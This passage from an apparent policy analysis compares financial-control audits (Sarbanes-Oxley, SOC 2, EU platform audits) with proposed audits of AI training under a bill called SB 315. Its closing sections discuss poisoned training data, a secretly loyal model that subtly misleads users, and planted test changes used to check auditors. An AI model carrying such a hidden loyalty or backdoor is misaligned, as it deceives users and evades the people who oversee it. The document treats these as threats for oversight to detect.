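The two costs should not be added together. A delayed fall in the share price hurts people who buy before it but helps those who sell to them, so much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors. The $719 million is closer to a real loss and is still nearly twice the saving. That figure depends on estimating which companies misreported and how they would have performed if they had fixed their controls, which is much harder than adding up audit fees.

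Shareholders of all exempt companies benefited from the savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the minority of companies that misreported. A chief executive who considers only whether an audit is worth its price to the company could reasonably decline it, even if investors as a group would be better off with it.

William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) found that small companies disclosed many more material weaknesses once they had to publish their own assessments of their controls, even without a separate audit of those controls. Requiring a public claim evidently has some effect by itself, which supports adding a management assertion to SB 315. The bill now requires an auditor but no assertion. The finding doesn't show that an assertion would be enough when the person signing it is the one suspected of wrongdoing.

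Signatures alone seem to have impressed investors less. In the summer of 2002, just before Section 302 took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices barely reacted, possibly because investors already had a good idea of whose accounts to trust.

#### Inspecting the auditors

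Auditors seem to respond to inspection. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) compared audit firms over time and found that when PCAOB inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm later gave more adverse opinions on controls. The additional adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were wrong, so the auditors weren't merely protecting themselves by criticising every company. Audit fees also rose. This is among the better evidence that an overseer changes what auditors find, and SB 315 has no such overseer.

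### What the audit costs

Companies don't report the price of a control audit separately, because the same firm audits the accounts and sends one bill. GAO therefore looked at total audit fees for 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's attestation between 2020 and 2022. In the year the exemption ended, their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors for a practice run.

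GAO warns that this sample doesn't represent all public companies. The figure excludes spending on the company's own staff and software. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, internal Sarbanes-Oxley costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. These costs include management's assessment, which exempt companies must also make.

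Some companies have seen much larger increases. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours the auditor spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. Both could be right if audit firms have become more cautious about what an inspector might criticise.

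Large companies pay more in total, but small ones pay more relative to their size because part of the cost is fixed. That is a weak reason to exempt the developers covered by SB 315, which have at least $500 million in revenue. For the smallest of them, $219,000 would be about 0.04% of revenue. An audit of training controls would cost more than that, because no auditor already knows the systems from auditing something else. At $5 million a year, it would cost the smallest covered developer 1% of its revenue and the largest a far smaller share.

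### The dispute over exemptions

GAO wrote its report for Representative Ann Wagner, who chaired the House subcommittee on capital markets, while Congress was considering further relief for newly listed companies. Less than a year later, the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion.

The SEC accepts that the audits are useful but argues that the benefit is too small to justify the cost at companies below that line. The companies that would remain covered make up 93.5% of the market's public float. The rest would still need an ordinary audit of their accounts, in which the auditor has to understand the relevant controls, evaluate their design and check that they are in place. If the auditor noticed a material weakness, it would have to tell management and the audit committee in writing.

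This fallback resembles a Type 1 report. The auditor's warning would also go to the company, not the public, although management would have to consider it in its own published assessment.

The SEC adds that much of the research comes from the first years of the Act. Auditors have since gained experience and better software, and they focus more on controls in ordinary audits. The costs and benefits of attestation may now both be smaller than the early studies found.

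Exempt companies could still buy the audit voluntarily, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. The SEC takes this as a sign that most managers think the audit isn't worth the money. It concedes that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. The findings of Ge and colleagues suggest that this concession is important.

Georgiev objects to the 93.5% figure because securities law protects people who invest in a particular company, not only those who invest in the whole market. Many of the companies that would lose their audits can also easily afford them. GE Vernova inherited a mature business, but would become exempt only because it separated from General Electric too recently. Georgiev would keep such companies covered and shorten the five-year wait for large spin-offs.

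The two sides also disagree about whether lower costs would persuade more companies to list. Georgiev cites research that attributes the decline in small listings mainly to other causes, including institutional investors' preferences. Other opponents argue that companies stay private because raising private money has become easy. GAO found the effect of earlier exemptions on listings unclear, because Congress introduced them alongside several other changes.

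Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, lists further arguments from the comment letters. Supporters say inflation and market growth have made the $700 million threshold outdated and that audit methods don't scale down well. Opponents reply that more complex technology makes independent checks of controls more necessary.

The Center for Audit Quality supports simpler categories but objects to the exemptions, which could cost its members substantial fees. The Financial Times estimates that $400 million in fees is at stake (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Spread over the 1,596 companies that would become exempt, that is about $250,000 each, close to GAO's median.

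The proposal could soon let several AI developers put off an auditor's opinion on their financial controls for five years. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed to go public on 1 June 2026, that OpenAI filed confidentially soon afterwards, and that their competitor SpaceX was due to list on 12 June. The opinion wouldn't cover training, but the auditor would have to test some of the access and change controls on their financial systems, which would accustom the companies to that kind of outside scrutiny.

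### Whether SOC 2 prevents breaches

There is very little research on whether SOC 2 reports make data breaches less likely, which is presumably what customers who ask for them hope. The closest good evidence is about financial audits.

Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied auditors who had reason to improve their testing of IT controls, either because PCAOB inspectors had criticised that testing or because the auditors had learned from a breach at another client. Both reasons arose outside the company whose security Liu measured, which makes it less likely that careful companies had simply chosen careful auditors.

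Clients of the auditors who improved were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. In interviews, accounting partners and industry professionals said this was because auditors push clients to strengthen controls and tell them about connections between their financial systems and other systems. Liu couldn't observe the clients' internal procedures directly and doesn't claim that auditing is the best way to prevent breaches.

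The result is encouraging for audits of IT controls in general, but it doesn't transfer easily to SOC 2. Criticism from PCAOB inspectors was one of the two things that made auditors improve, and those inspectors don't inspect SOC 2 work. The result also shows only that better testing helped, not that having a report helps regardless of its quality.

SOC 2 itself would be difficult to study. There is no public register of reports, and most are confidential. Companies that hold sensitive data are more likely to need a report and also more likely to attract attackers, so companies with reports could suffer more breaches than others even if SOC 2 worked well. They might also be better at noticing breaches. Two reports can cover entirely different systems, and if the allegations against Delve are right, some describe examinations that barely took place.

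If a large customer required some suppliers to obtain SOC 2 reports earlier than others, researchers could learn more by comparing breaches at those suppliers with breaches at similar suppliers that could wait. The comparison would still test protection against intruders and careless staff better than protection against an authorised employee who alters a computation without stealing anything.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

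The European Union already requires this kind of audit outside finance and information security. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints about illegal content and assessing the risks its service creates for society.

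The European Commission borrowed heavily from accounting in its rules for these audits. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and plan their work around inherent, control and detection risk. For each duty, they reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the Act's duties negative, much as one material weakness does under Sarbanes-Oxley.

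The first large group of reports came out in late 2024. The Big Four accounting firms did most of the audits, but the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. Several services received negative opinions, which is a better sign than uniformly clean opinions would have been, because the companies chose and paid their auditors.

The auditors had trouble with the criteria for judging compliance. The Act requires platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, but nobody has settled how to measure whether, for example, a change to a recommendation system was effective enough. Under the Commission's rules, each company gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so two auditors can reach the same conclusion about two platforms after applying quite different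 tests. SB 315 could create the same problem because it lets developers write their own frameworks.

Auditors who can't reach a conclusion on a duty have to explain why. In the first round, some declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They may have wanted to avoid contradicting the regulator, but this left readers without an opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

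The European Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits were not the first warning in the best-known cases. Its case against X, which began in December 2023, led to a €120 million fine two years later. The audits may still have led companies to fix problems without publicity, because a company that receives recommendations must say within a month how it will carry them out or why it won't.

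Later audits cover more than the first ones. Since July 2025, auditors have also had to check whether companies that signed the EU's code on disinformation keep their commitments under it. A second audit can test whether the company acted on the first one's recommendations. But repeating audits doesn't by itself fix vague criteria, because a company that sets itself an easy benchmark can meet it every year.

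### What depends on finance

Double-entry bookkeeping makes financial fraud hard to keep up. Every transaction appears in at least two accounts, so a false sale also creates a false debt from a customer. The company must eventually pretend to collect the debt, write it off or move it to another account. Wirecard had to invent cash to match its invented profits, and the fraud was exposed when someone checked the cash with the banks. A poisoned dataset creates no false balance that staff must later explain. If auditors gave warning of only about three in ten financial frauds with the help of double-entry bookkeeping, there is no reason to expect them to do better on AI training without it.

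The pressures that discourage disclosure also exist outside financial reporting. Rice and Weber found that companies that needed outside capital were less likely to warn of weaknesses in their controls, and AI developers need a great deal of capital. A developer about to raise money would have a strong reason to argue that a weakness wasn't material.

In financial auditing, shareholders who lose money on false accounts can also sue the company and sometimes its auditor, and lawyers will take the case because the losses are large and easy to calculate. Someone subtly misled by a secretly loyal model might never find out, and would struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm. Under SB 315, only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. Section 404 has been weakly enforced despite a well-staffed federal regulator, which suggests that one state office shouldn't have to provide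 all the deterrence.

The largest difference may be how much anyone can learn from experience. Researchers could study Sarbanes-Oxley because thousands of companies file accounts and a few per cent of them restate each year. If there were ten frontier developers, and somebody tampered with training at 2% of them in an average year, there would be one case every five years. Some cases would never be discovered, and the rest would be too few to show whether audits were working.

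An overseer would have to create its own test cases. If a developer's board agreed, a small team could make harmless unauthorised changes to training and check whether the auditor found them. By the sampling formula for approvals, catching all of 29 such changes would show with 95% confidence that the auditor misses fewer than 10% of changes of that kind. Companies already hire people to attack their networks in this way. Financial regulators can't easily do the same, because planting false entries in a listed company's books could mislead investors, but a developer can plant a change in a training run and discard the model afterwards.
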